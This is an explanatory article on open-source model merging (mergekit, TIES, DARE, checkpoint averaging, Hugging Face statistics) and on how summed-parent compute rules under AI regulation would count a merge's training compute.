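# Summed-parent compute rules and open-source model merging

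## Merged models, compute thresholds and the idea of adding up the parents

A merged model, or merge, is an AI model made by combining the weights of two or more existing models, called its parents, usually with no further training. Merging takes so little computing that hobbyists do it at home, using models that companies and other hobbyists have published for download. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law or international agreement imposes duties or a ban. Applying a threshold to a merge requires deciding how much training computation to count. A summed-parent rule counts the training computation of all the parents added together. This closes an obvious way around the threshold, but it can also put a hobbyist's merge in the same legal class as the most powerful models in the world.

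### Weights, base models, fine-tunes and merges

A language model is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters, which set how strongly each small processing unit in a network affects the units in the next layer. During training, the model makes a prediction, and a program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

Developers train models in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. In pre-training, they train the model on a very large and varied dataset, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model. Further training on a smaller, selected dataset produces a fine-tune, a version of the base model that is better at a particular task, such as reading X-rays or holding a conversation. Once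 a developer publishes a base model's weights, other people can fine-tune it too.

Now suppose that two people download the same base model. One fine-tunes it on computer code and the other on Japanese text. Their two files have the same layout, so the first parameter in one corresponds to the first parameter in the other, and so on through billions of them. A third person takes both files and averages them position by position. With three invented parameters, it looks like this:

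| Parameter | Base model | Code fine-tune | Japanese fine-tune | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Second | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.10 | −1.15 |
| Third | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The third person trained nothing and needed no data. In the top row, the two fine-tunes moved the number in opposite directions, and the merge lands between them. In the other rows, only one fine-tune moved it, and the merge keeps half of the change. Half of a change is often enough to preserve a skill, though there is no obvious reason why it should be. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the technique, describes merges of this kind, in which a model that can code and a model that handles Japanese yield one that can code in Japanese. Many recipes more elaborate than the plain average still run on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics chip.

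Averaging works because the parents share a base model. Two networks that start training from different random numbers can end up doing the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated numbers. Fine-tunes of one base model mostly keep the order set in pre-training, so people who merge models tend to pick parents that come from the same original training run. The code fine-tune and the Japanese one share nearly all of their computation, which was done only once, so adding up their totals would count it twice.

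### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for numbers with decimals. FLOP should not be confused with FLOPS, which measures speed in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

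For most language models there is a shortcut, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also offer to developers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from what happens to each parameter as each token goes by. Making the prediction costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the correction costs about four more. (Some models switch on only part of their network for each token. For those, P should be the number of active parameters.)

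Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, which is a common size for a model that people run at home:

C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 3,800 A100s running at full advertised speed for a week. A real training run would need more, since chips reach perhaps half that speed in practice. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million, assuming optimistic prices, so this run would cost about $500,000. The model is still modest. The EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" only above 10^25 FLOP, about fourteen times as much compute, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays an estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

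Averaging two such models takes one addition and one halving per parameter, or 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP in total. The pre-training run used about 45 trillion times as much compute.

### Why regulators use the number, and how good it is

Regulators would like to know how much harm a model could do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists, and measuring it afterwards is slow and contested. Developers can estimate the training compute for a large run before it begins, because they have to budget for it, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing their data or designs. Heim and Koessler add two more advantages of using compute that will matter for merges. It is hard to cheat on, because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. It also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold covers rich companies without affecting students and small firms.

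Compute thresholds are useful only if training compute is related to danger, and three links connect the two. More training compute goes with a lower loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and this relationship is so regular that researchers call it a scaling law. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability on practical tasks. Greater capability tends to mean greater risk, because a capable model is more useful to someone with bad intentions and because more people come to depend on it. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds but call compute a very crude proxy for risk, since none of the three links is tight.

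Compute is a crude guide to a model's performance. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. In their fitted curve, ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, but it explained only about a third of the differences across all 809 models. Even after allowing for who built a model and when, big developers' models differed 41-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles in how efficiently they turned compute into performance.

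So the compute figure works best at the very top, where regulators most want to use it. Someone merging models on a home computer is usually working far below that level, where the figure is least informative. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which base models with more compute sometimes score lower than smaller ones, while the best performance anyone reaches after further training rises steadily with compute. Compute seems to be a better guide to the best performance achievable than to the performance of any particular model.

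A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, which argues for lowering it, while more developers can afford to cross it, which argues for raising it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its figure and that it had not committed to doing so. A count of training compute also leaves out other factors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from fine-tuning and similar techniques and from letting models compute for longer during use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that the figure doesn't account for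 how widely a model spreads.

Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper, describes one camp that favours them if governments design them well, another that would avoid them as poor proxies for risk (the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker is its best-known member), and a third that would use them only alongside other measures. The camps are closer than they sound. Heim and Koessler want the threshold only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and *Beyond Training* (2026) also keeps it as a pre-screen. A crude filter does little harm if a model it flags can be cleared by a quick review, but considerably more if the filter alone decides the outcome.

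### The dilemma

All of these arguments, for and against, are about a model that one developer produced by spending a certain amount of compute on it. Scaling laws describe what happens when a training run gets bigger. They don't cover the combined compute of several finished models, because there was little reason to add it up until people began merging models.

One way to measure a merged model's compute is to count only the merging step. For the two 8-billion-parameter fine-tunes, that gives 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP, far below any threshold. But a company could then split a large training effort into branches, keep each branch under the limit, and combine the results into a model whose official compute is close to zero. Compute would no longer be hard to cheat on, because the developer could use the full amount while almost none of it counted. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training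 Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper, note that some large developers already merge parallel training branches routinely. These developers do it for quality, not to avoid a rule, but the same technique could be used to stay under a threshold.

The other way is to add the parents' compute to the merge's count, but then the count no longer tracks spending. Merging the code fine-tune with the Japanese one gives a summed-parent count of 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP, plus a little for the fine-tuning, which Heim and Koessler put at usually around 1% of pre-training. That sum counts a single pre-training run of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP twice. With fourteen fine-tunes of the same base, the total passes 10^25 FLOP, a count similar to that of models that cost millions of dollars to train, even though the file is no larger than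 before and the person who made it may have spent only an evening and the price of some electricity.

Double counting is the clearest part of the problem, but not all of it. Erben and colleagues point out that even when the parents have no common ancestor, the compute of two merged models could add up without a proportional gain in capabilities. They therefore ask regulators for specific guidance on merging. They also warn that any definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to look for designs that meet its wording but defeat its purpose. That warning describes the first horn of the dilemma fairly well, and it is also a reason not to relax the second too casually.

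A summed-parent rule is too broad if it imposes duties on models that lack the property its threshold is meant to catch. The Commission's guidelines give an example involving a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to identify general-purpose models. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech exceeds this threshold and produces text, but the Commission does not treat it as general-purpose because it can do only one thing. At 10^25 FLOP, the relevant property is capability that matches or exceeds that of the most advanced models. A merge of two fine-tunes of a frontier model may well be a frontier model, so a rule is not too broad merely because it catches a hobbyist or a file that took five minutes to make. But a rule that puts the fourteen-parent merge of small models in the same class is too broad, unless averaging has made that merge as capable as the most advanced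 models.

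## How a merge is made and what it costs

The usual tool for merging language models is mergekit, a free program from the American company Arcee AI. Its main author, Charles Goddard, put the first version online in August 2023, and ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, lists a new release in October 2026. The program reads files of weights, does simple arithmetic on them and writes the result to a new file. The arithmetic takes so little computation that the program spends most of its time reading from and writing to the disk.

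### From recipe to finished file

A user starts by writing a recipe, a short text file in a format called YAML. To merge a code fine-tune with a Japanese one in equal parts, the whole recipe could be this (with invented file names):

```
merge_method: linear
models:
  - model: code-fine-tune
    parameters:
      weight: 0.5
  - model: japanese-fine-tune
    parameters:
      weight: 0.5
dtype: bfloat16
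```

The first line specifies the merging method, the two weights set each parent's share, and the last line sets the number format, here 16 bits per parameter. According to the documentation for Arcee AI's *mergekit*, some methods also require the recipe to specify a base model. A user can also vary the shares by layer (the layers are the successive stages through which a model processes its input), so that one parent dominates the early layers and another the late ones. A single command then starts the merge.

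A model file stores its weights in named tables of numbers called tensors, each with a particular job in a particular layer. Mergekit matches the parents' tensors by name and applies the chosen rule to them, as *LLMTailor* (2026) describes. Two 8-billion-parameter parents and their merge take up about 48 GB at two bytes per parameter, which is more memory than most home computers have, so mergekit never holds them all in memory at once. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) explain in *Arcee's MergeKit* that the program first builds a graph of every operation in the recipe and orders the operations to keep memory use low. It then loads only the tensors required for the next operation and discards intermediate results once no later step uses them. This allows a laptop without a graphics chip to perform the merge.

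Merging is slightly more complicated when fine-tuners have added tokens, such as a marker for the start of a user's message, because the parents' token tables no longer have the same rows. By default, mergekit gives the merged model every token that any parent has. If a parent lacks a token, mergekit fills the gap with the base model's numbers for it. If the base model lacks it too, mergekit uses another parent's numbers or an average.

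When the merge finishes, the program writes the new weights to a folder, along with a page of basic information about the merge. The user can publish that page unchanged, edit it or replace it, so a truthful account of the parents depends on the user. The merged model can also be a parent in another merge. A companion script, mergekit-multi, runs several recipes in sequence, and later recipes can use earlier results as parents.

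### Five ways to combine the numbers

Write θ for all of a model's weights in one long list. The linear method takes a weighted average of n parents, with shares w that normally add up to 1:

θ_merge = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, blends two parents along an arc instead of a straight line. If φ is the angle between the two lists of weights, treated as directions in space, and t runs from 0 (all first parent) to 1 (all second), the formula, which tianpan.co's *Model Merging in Production* (2026) writes out, is:

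θ_merge = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] × θ₁ + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] × θ₂

The arc matters when the parents point in quite different directions. Halfway between two perpendicular lists of length 1, the linear method gives a list of length 0.71, so all the weights have shrunk, while SLERP gives one of length 1. When the parents point in nearly the same direction, φ is small, the two fractions are close to 1 − t and t, and SLERP is almost the same as the linear method.

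Task arithmetic works on changes instead of whole models. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the task vector, τ, which is what remains after subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tune's. The merge adds the task vectors together, scales them by a number λ and puts them back on the base:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base

θ_merge = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

With two parents and λ = 0.5, this is the plain average. A larger λ keeps more of each fine-tune's change. The 2022 paper also subtracted task vectors to make models forget a task or produce less toxic text.

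Adding changes goes wrong when they interfere. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified two causes. One fine-tune may have changed a parameter for an important reason while the others barely touched it, and averaging then dilutes the important change. Or two fine-tunes may have pushed the same parameter in opposite directions, so that the changes cancel. Their method, TIES, has three steps:

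1. Trim. In each task vector, keep only the largest changes (20% of them in the standard recipe) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign. For each parameter, add up the remaining changes across all parents and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Merge. For each parameter, average only the changes that have the elected sign, leaving out zeros, then multiply by λ and add the result to the base.

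In symbols, with τ̂ for a trimmed task vector and working on one parameter at a time:

s = sign(τ̂₁ + τ̂₂ + … + τ̂ₙ)

θ_merge = θ_base + λ × mean of those τ̂ᵢ whose sign is s

Yadav and colleagues tested trimming on eleven fine-tunes and found that keeping only the largest fifth of the changes gave results comparable to keeping all of them.

The table applies three of the methods to three invented parameters. It skips the trimming step, which makes little sense with so few numbers.

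| Parameter | Base | Code change | Japanese change | Plain average | Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | TIES, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | +0.08 | −0.04 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Second | −1.20 | 0 | +0.10 | −1.15 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Third | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In the first row the code change is the larger, so TIES keeps it whole and throws the Japanese one away.

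DARE, short for "drop and rescale", is a treatment for task vectors before a merge by task arithmetic or TIES. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, delete each change at random with probability p and divide the survivors by 1 − p:

τ̂ = 0 with probability p, and τ / (1 − p) otherwise

At p = 0.9, nine in ten changes are removed and the rest are multiplied by ten. The expected value of each change is still τ, because (1 − p) × τ / (1 − p) = τ. Each unit in a network sums many weighted inputs, so the effects of the removed and enlarged changes roughly cancel. With most changes removed, two fine-tunes rarely alter the same parameter, so they interfere less.

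DARE works only when training has changed the parameters very little. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes parameters by less than 0.002 (the table uses far larger changes for legibility). When a developer continues pre-training on a large new dataset, the changes reach about 0.03, and DARE stops working.

### Stacking layers and assembling experts

mergekit can also build a model without blending any numbers. Its "passthrough" method copies whole layers from the parents and stacks them, say the first 24 layers of one model followed by the last 24 of another. Hobbyists call this frankenmerging, and the best-known product is Goliath-120b, named for its roughly 120 billion parameters. A layer in such a stack receives input from a layer it never trained with, and often the result is a model that can't produce meaningful text. Some developers therefore use stacking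 only as a first step and train the model afterwards, as the makers of SOLAR-10.7B did.

Another script builds a mixture of experts, a larger model with several parallel sub-networks ("experts") and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The script makes the experts from ordinary models. It can set up the router without training, using the internal states that sample prompts produce, or initialize it randomly for someone to train later.

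### Which methods need a common base

Linear averaging, SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE all need parents that descend from the same base model. For the last three this is partly by definition, since a task vector is a difference from a base, and adding differences from two unrelated bases has no clear meaning. All five also combine weights position by position, which works only if the parents' units are in the same order. Yadav and colleagues summarise earlier experiments as showing that two networks that shared the first part of their training can often be averaged without losing accuracy, but that averaging two trained entirely separately can be catastrophic.

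Researchers have tried to lift the restriction by reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging. Crisostomi developed a version that aligns several networks at once. Goddard and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such techniques were much less widely adopted than common-base merging, and Crisostomi's experiments with merged language models used only descendants of one base, Mistral-7B. Stacking doesn't require position-by-position agreement, so the layers can come from unrelated models, at least if their dimensions fit together.

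Because merges that blend weights need a common base, double counting is the normal case for them under a summed-parent rule.

### Hardware, time and operations

Arcee AI's documentation says that a merge can run entirely on a CPU, an ordinary computer's main processor, or on a graphics card with as little as 8 GB of memory. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *MergePipe*, measured times on a server with two CPUs, 64 cores and no graphics card, merging fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. With conventional merging scripts, they got the following:

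| Method | 2 fine-tunes | 20 fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 31 seconds | 6 minutes |
| DARE | 79 seconds | 8 minutes |
| TIES | 7 minutes | 20 minutes |

A home computer would probably be slower, but not by enough to matter for policy. Crisostomi timed a SLERP merge of 7-billion-parameter models on single graphics cards. It took 135 seconds on an Nvidia 3090, a gaming card, and 160 seconds on its faster successor, the 4090. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the time for their averaging runs roughly followed the volume of data moved, which was 32 GB of parameters for two fine-tunes and 171 GB for twenty. Their own program reads only selected parts of each fine-tune, and it cut the two-parent TIES merge to 37 seconds.

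For larger models, the amount of data read and written gives a rough estimate of how long a merge takes. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. Merging two of them means reading 280 GB and writing 140 GB, which takes seven minutes on a drive that moves a gigabyte per second.

The number of operations is easy to work out. A weighted average needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each parent, so for two 70-billion-parameter parents:

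2 × 2 × (70 × 10^9) = 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP

An A100 chip at full speed could do that in under a thousandth of a second, if the data were already in place. Training one such base model on 15 trillion tokens costs, by the usual shortcut:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The training run used about 20 trillion times as much compute as the merge. Model size doesn't affect that ratio. Merging n models with P parameters each takes 2nP operations, and training one on D tokens takes 6PD, so P cancels and the ratio is 3D/n. Merging two models takes as much compute as training one of them on two-thirds of a token.

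TIES and DARE do more work per parameter because they rank changes, compare signs or draw random numbers. If an elaborate recipe took a hundred operations per parameter, the total would be 7 × 10^12 FLOP, still about a trillionth of the compute used in the training run.

### Searching for a good recipe

When merging takes much compute, most of it goes to choosing the recipe. Shares, trimming levels and λ all affect the result, and hobbyists mostly set them by habit and trial and error. Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI in Tokyo automated the choice in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). They wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese, so they merged one Japanese and two mathematical fine-tunes of Mistral-7B. An evolutionary algorithm generated settings for DARE and TIES, mergekit-style arithmetic produced each merge, and the team scored it on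 1,069 maths problems. The algorithm used the scores to improve the settings, and after 1,000 trials the team kept the best model.

A second search covered ways of stacking layers. Two models with 32 layers each, laid out three times, gave 192 slots that the algorithm could switch on or off, for 2^192 possible stacks. The search ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates each. It also adjusted how strongly each layer's output fed into the next, to help layers process unfamiliar input. Without those adjustments, the finished model's accuracy fell by more than 20 percent.

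Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimate in *MERGE³* that the 1,000-trial search takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. That figure looks right. The search needed about 1.07 million answers, and a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP per output token, so the total allows about 270 tokens per answer, a reasonable length for a worked solution. Crisostomi estimates that the whole search would take 62 days on one Nvidia 4090.

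Sakana AI's search used about a hundred million times as much compute as the arithmetic of a single merge. The 8-billion-parameter pre-training run estimated earlier used about 180,000 times as much compute as the search. A search over 70-billion-parameter parents would use roughly ten times as much compute as Sakana AI's, but it would be no larger a fraction of the compute needed to train one of those parents.

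Other searches use less compute, and a hobbyist with one good graphics card could run them. Mencattini and colleagues tested each candidate on a small sample of problems and estimated its score on the rest with a statistical model from the analysis of school examinations. This cut the compute about fifty-fold, to 7.7 × 10^16 FLOP. By Crisostomi's figures, such a search tries 175 candidates in 10 to 21 hours on one 4090, though the best merges it found solved 34 to 42% of the Japanese problems, against 49% for Sakana AI's model. *AutoMerge* (2026) reports 31 hours and 19 GB of graphics memory for a different kind of search, over merges of two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models.

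### Averaging the checkpoints of one run

AI laboratories use the same arithmetic within a training run. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, and can average several late checkpoints into the version they release. These checkpoints share nearly all their training, so they meet the common-base requirement more easily than any two fine-tunes do.

Developers average checkpoints to reduce noise. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a report on an image generator, explains that the mix of training data varies a little from step to step, so test scores keep fluctuating even after a model has stopped improving overall. A single checkpoint reflects random variation in its last few steps, which averaging several checkpoints smooths out. Opinions differ on how large a share each checkpoint should have in the average. *Extra-Merge* (2026) uses equal shares, following a 2025 study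 by Li and colleagues that found them better for language-model pre-training than giving older checkpoints smaller shares.

Wang and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 (2025) among large models whose developers used merging in some form. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of A.X K2, a mixture-of-experts language model, finished pre-training by averaging its final six checkpoints. The checkpoints were spaced about 1.6 billion tokens apart, and newer ones were given more weight. The averaged model consistently performed better than any of the six.

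NVIDIA also used merging to check a model's progress during training. Developers usually shrink the weight adjustments towards the end of training, which improves the model, so a half-finished model looks worse than it will turn out. To see how a run is going, they would normally have to branch off a short extra run with shrinking adjustments. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), averaging recent checkpoints gave NVIDIA a similar estimate without the extra training. The averaged models' advantage over ordinary checkpoints mostly disappeared in the last 5 trillion of the run's 25 trillion tokens, but NVIDIA still chose an averaged model as the base for further training.

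Averaging checkpoints doesn't always help. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 averages against the best single checkpoint and kept the single checkpoint. Methods designed for fine-tunes may do even worse. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) tried several on a pool of 25 checkpoints, and even the best TIES setting fell short of the final checkpoint alone. According to the paper, this is because successive checkpoints contain overlapping stretches of one training path, whereas TIES is meant for separate skills that interfere with each other.

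A.X K2's six checkpoints share almost the entire training run, so a summed-parent rule that treated checkpoints as parents would assign the released model nearly six times the compute its developer used.

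## Community merges on Hugging Face and its leaderboard

Most public merges are on Hugging Face, an American company's website where anyone can upload a model or download one for free. The site had 2.96 million model repositories (folders that each hold one model's files) in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research. Uploaders can label a model as a merge and name its parents, and nearly all published figures on merging rely on these labels.

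### How many merges there are

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the labels of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, and the description pages of the two-thirds or so that had one. The labels link a derivative to its parent and give its type. Derivatives include fine-tunes, merges, adapters (small add-on files that adjust a larger model) and quantised copies (compressed versions that store each weight in fewer bits). By following the links, they assembled family trees, some of them nearly 40 generations deep.

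Merges don't fit into a family tree, because a tree allows each model only one parent. Laufer and colleagues therefore left merges out of their main analysis and used only the first-listed parent to measure how deep the families go. They give no total for merges, describing them only as "considerably more rare" than other derivatives. If merging spreads, they expect it to join separate families until nearly every model on the site belongs to one network.

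For an actual count, the best source is Rahman, Gao and Ji (2025), in *HuggingGraph*. They gathered the site's labels on 30 June 2025 and filled some of the gaps by searching description pages for phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2". This let them classify 334,020 models:

| Type of model | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes | 115,211 | 34.5% |
| Quantised copies | 98,143 | 29.4% |
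| Adapters | 79,254 | 23.7% |
| Base models | 28,384 | 8.5% |
| Merges | 13,028 | 3.9% |

Hugging Face hosted about 1.8 million models at that point, and the merges that Rahman and colleagues could identify made up 0.7% of them. The real share is probably higher, since most uploaders don't record where their models came from.

Some of the labels also use the word "merge" loosely. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) cites Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, which the site's records link "through merging" to a Qwen language model and a Google image model. The two models have different architectures and do different jobs, so nobody could average their weights. Nvidia used them as separate components of one larger model. A rule that relied on Hugging Face's labels would treat Eagle2.5-8B the same as a hobbyist's average of two fine-tunes.

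The 2026 figures cover derivatives of all types. On 3 February 2026 the site had 2,556,240 models, and *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found 741,419 recorded links from one model to another. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's 2026 report, gives 151,448 derivatives for Alibaba's Qwen models alone, with another 180 to 210 appearing every day. If merges still make up 0.7% of the site, about 21,000 of the 2.96 million repositories in August 2026 would be labelled merges. This estimate is rough because the share may well have changed in a year.

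### Which models people merge

People mostly merge language models. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) mapped about 63,000 documented models and found that merging was about 35 times more common among language models than vision models.

Within language models it depends heavily on the base. Rahman and colleagues list the base models with the most descendants, and nine of them appear here in order of size, with shares calculated from their counts. The number before the B in each name is the parameter count in billions, so Llama-3.1-70B has 70 billion.

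| Base model | All descendants | Merges | Merges as share of descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3,521 | 46 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3,645 | 248 | 7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 6,744 | 1,254 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,733 | 1,132 | 17% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,633 | 1,967 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7,544 | 1,693 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3,362 | 1,166 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3,909 | 1,049 | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4,063 | 2,519 | 62% |

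The shares are approximate. For several of these base models, the counts of fine-tunes, adapters, quantised copies and merges add up to more than the total, so some models must fall into two categories. For instance, a quantised copy of a merge could count as both.

Even so, people hardly ever merge the smallest models, while merges are the largest group of descendants for the 70-billion-parameter one. The hardware needed for fine-tuning probably explains much of this. Almost anyone can fine-tune a model with half a billion parameters, so there is little reason to merge instead. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model takes hardware that few hobbyists own, but they can merge two of them in minutes on an ordinary computer with enough disk space. Llama-3.1-70B has 698 fine-tunes among its descendants, against 1,710 for Llama-3.1-8B. The 70B model also took the most compute to train of any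 in the table, so under a summed-parent rule its merges would be the first to reach a compute threshold.

Merges also become parents of further merges. The longest line of descent that Rahman and colleagues found below any of the leading base models starts from the chat version of Llama-3-8B and has 34 levels. Fine-tuning alone can also produce a long line, such as the 39 steps that lead to command-r-1-layer in their data.

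If every generation merges two models, a merged model has two parents, four grandparents and 1,024 ancestor positions ten generations back. The same few models must fill most of those positions, because the usual merging methods only work on parents with a common base.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

From 2023 to 2025 Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable language models. Anyone could submit a model, and Hugging Face would run it through a fixed set of tests at no charge. The first version ranked models by their average score on six tests, all of them well known at the time:

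- ARC, which has school science questions
- HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage
- MMLU, with exam questions from dozens of subjects
- TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions
- Winogrande, where the model works out what a pronoun refers to
- GSM8K, a set of school maths problems

Merges did very well on the leaderboard. Goddard and colleagues, who make mergekit and so had an interest in the result, counted them on 15 March 2024. Merges held 20% of the top 50 places and 34% of the top 100, which means they held nearly half of places 51 to 100. The best models with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, Phigments12 and M7-7b, were both merges from the same account, liminerity. The third-best 13-billion-parameter model was also a merge. In a 2026 thesis, Crisostomi puts merges at roughly 30% of the leaderboard's models, but that figure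 must describe an earlier date, since the leaderboard had closed by then.

Vake, Šinik and colleagues (2025), in *Is Open Source the Future of AI?*, tracked the leaderboard's first version and found that merges took off only at the start of 2024. Within months there were almost as many merges as chat models. The average scores of most other types of model rose over the period, but the average for merges stayed about where it had started, which was high. Vake and colleagues suggest that merges were too new to show a trend and had little room to improve. A simpler explanation is that people were merging the best fine-tunes available, so a merge started near the level of its parents and then needed better parents to score higher.

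By then, users were complaining that merges of merges were crowding the ranking. Many of the leading 7-billion-parameter entries were recombinations of one another, and it was hard to tell what any of them had added. Vake and colleagues had the same difficulty measuring how much the community had improved each base model. They had to exclude merges because the records often omitted the base model or named only one, and because the same base could enter a merge's ancestry at several steps.

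The other complaint was about contamination. A model is contaminated if its training data included the test questions or close copies of them, so that it can score well using memorized answers. A merge can inherit some of those answers from a contaminated parent and pass them on to its descendants. The person who makes the merge may not know this, since they may never have seen the training data. Because people chose parents by their leaderboard scores, a contaminated model was especially likely to become a popular parent.

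Scores could be inflated even without contamination, because merges take so little compute that someone can make many and submit only the highest scorer. Suppose someone makes 20 merges that can each answer 75% of a certain kind of question, and tests them on 1,000 such questions. Luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If the merges made their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 would score about 77.6% on average. Merges of the same parents make many of the same mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

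Hugging Face responded by flagging suspect models and adding a filter that let visitors hide merges. In June 2024 it froze the first leaderboard and opened a second with six harder tests, including MMLU-Pro. It said that the leading models had similar scores near the top of the old tests and that some newer models showed signs of contamination. It closed the second leaderboard in March 2025, saying the tests were becoming obsolete and could encourage people to pursue improvements that no longer mattered.

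The 7-billion-parameter merges that led their class on the leaderboard in March 2024 are now far behind current models of any kind, so their rankings are no guide to what a merge can do today. The episode does show how people behave when merging takes very little compute and there is a public score to beat.

### Who makes merges, and why

Vake and colleagues counted 1,829 authors on the leaderboard. The ten most active had produced 8% of the models, and the 200 most active about half. Most repositories belonged to a single person or account. About 85% of downloads went to models of at most 15 billion parameters, which people can run at home. These figures cover all models on the leaderboard, so merges alone may look different.

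Horwitz and colleagues measured a model's influence by how often people downloaded its descendants. Merged language models had 30% more influence on average than unmerged ones from the same parent. Horwitz and colleagues do not claim that merging caused the difference. People tend to merge models that are already good and popular, so the merge may instead benefit from its parents' reputation.

For many of these people, merging is a hobby. Elsephire, a Hugging Face user, maintains *Fused Models*, a public collection of merges made by task arithmetic and similar methods. Crisostomi points out that merging takes much less skill than fine-tuning, which usually requires custom code and carefully adjusted training settings. Someone who merges two models may only have to choose how much of each to use. They also don't need the parents' training data, which fine-tuners often don't publish.

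Role-play and fiction are another large part of the hobby. People who use models this way care about prose style and whether a character stays consistent over a long conversation. Standard tests don't measure either, so these users try different merges and keep the ones they like. MythoMax-L2-13B, a merge from 2023, was a favourite for a long time.

Other merges serve a particular language. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) describes an attempt to make a Thai model reason at length before it answers, and includes the full mergekit recipes. Both parents had 70 billion parameters, and one was a version of Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. In one recipe the Thai model had three times the weight of the reasoning model, and in another the weights were reversed. The recipes also used DARE to drop 70% of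 the changes from whichever parent had the smaller weight.

Merging can also repair fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning a model for a narrow job can damage its general abilities, such as following instructions, and merging it with its base model can restore some of them. Crisostomi cites examples from robotics and the study of animal sounds.

Companies merge models as well. Goddard and colleagues mention OpenPipe, a start-up that merged several fine-tunes of Mistral-7B to get a better starting point for further training. According to an overview by Crisostomi, much larger developers have found merging useful, including ByteDance for pre-training and Cohere for its Command A model. A rule for merges would therefore apply both to people writing fiction at home and to companies that train their own models from scratch.

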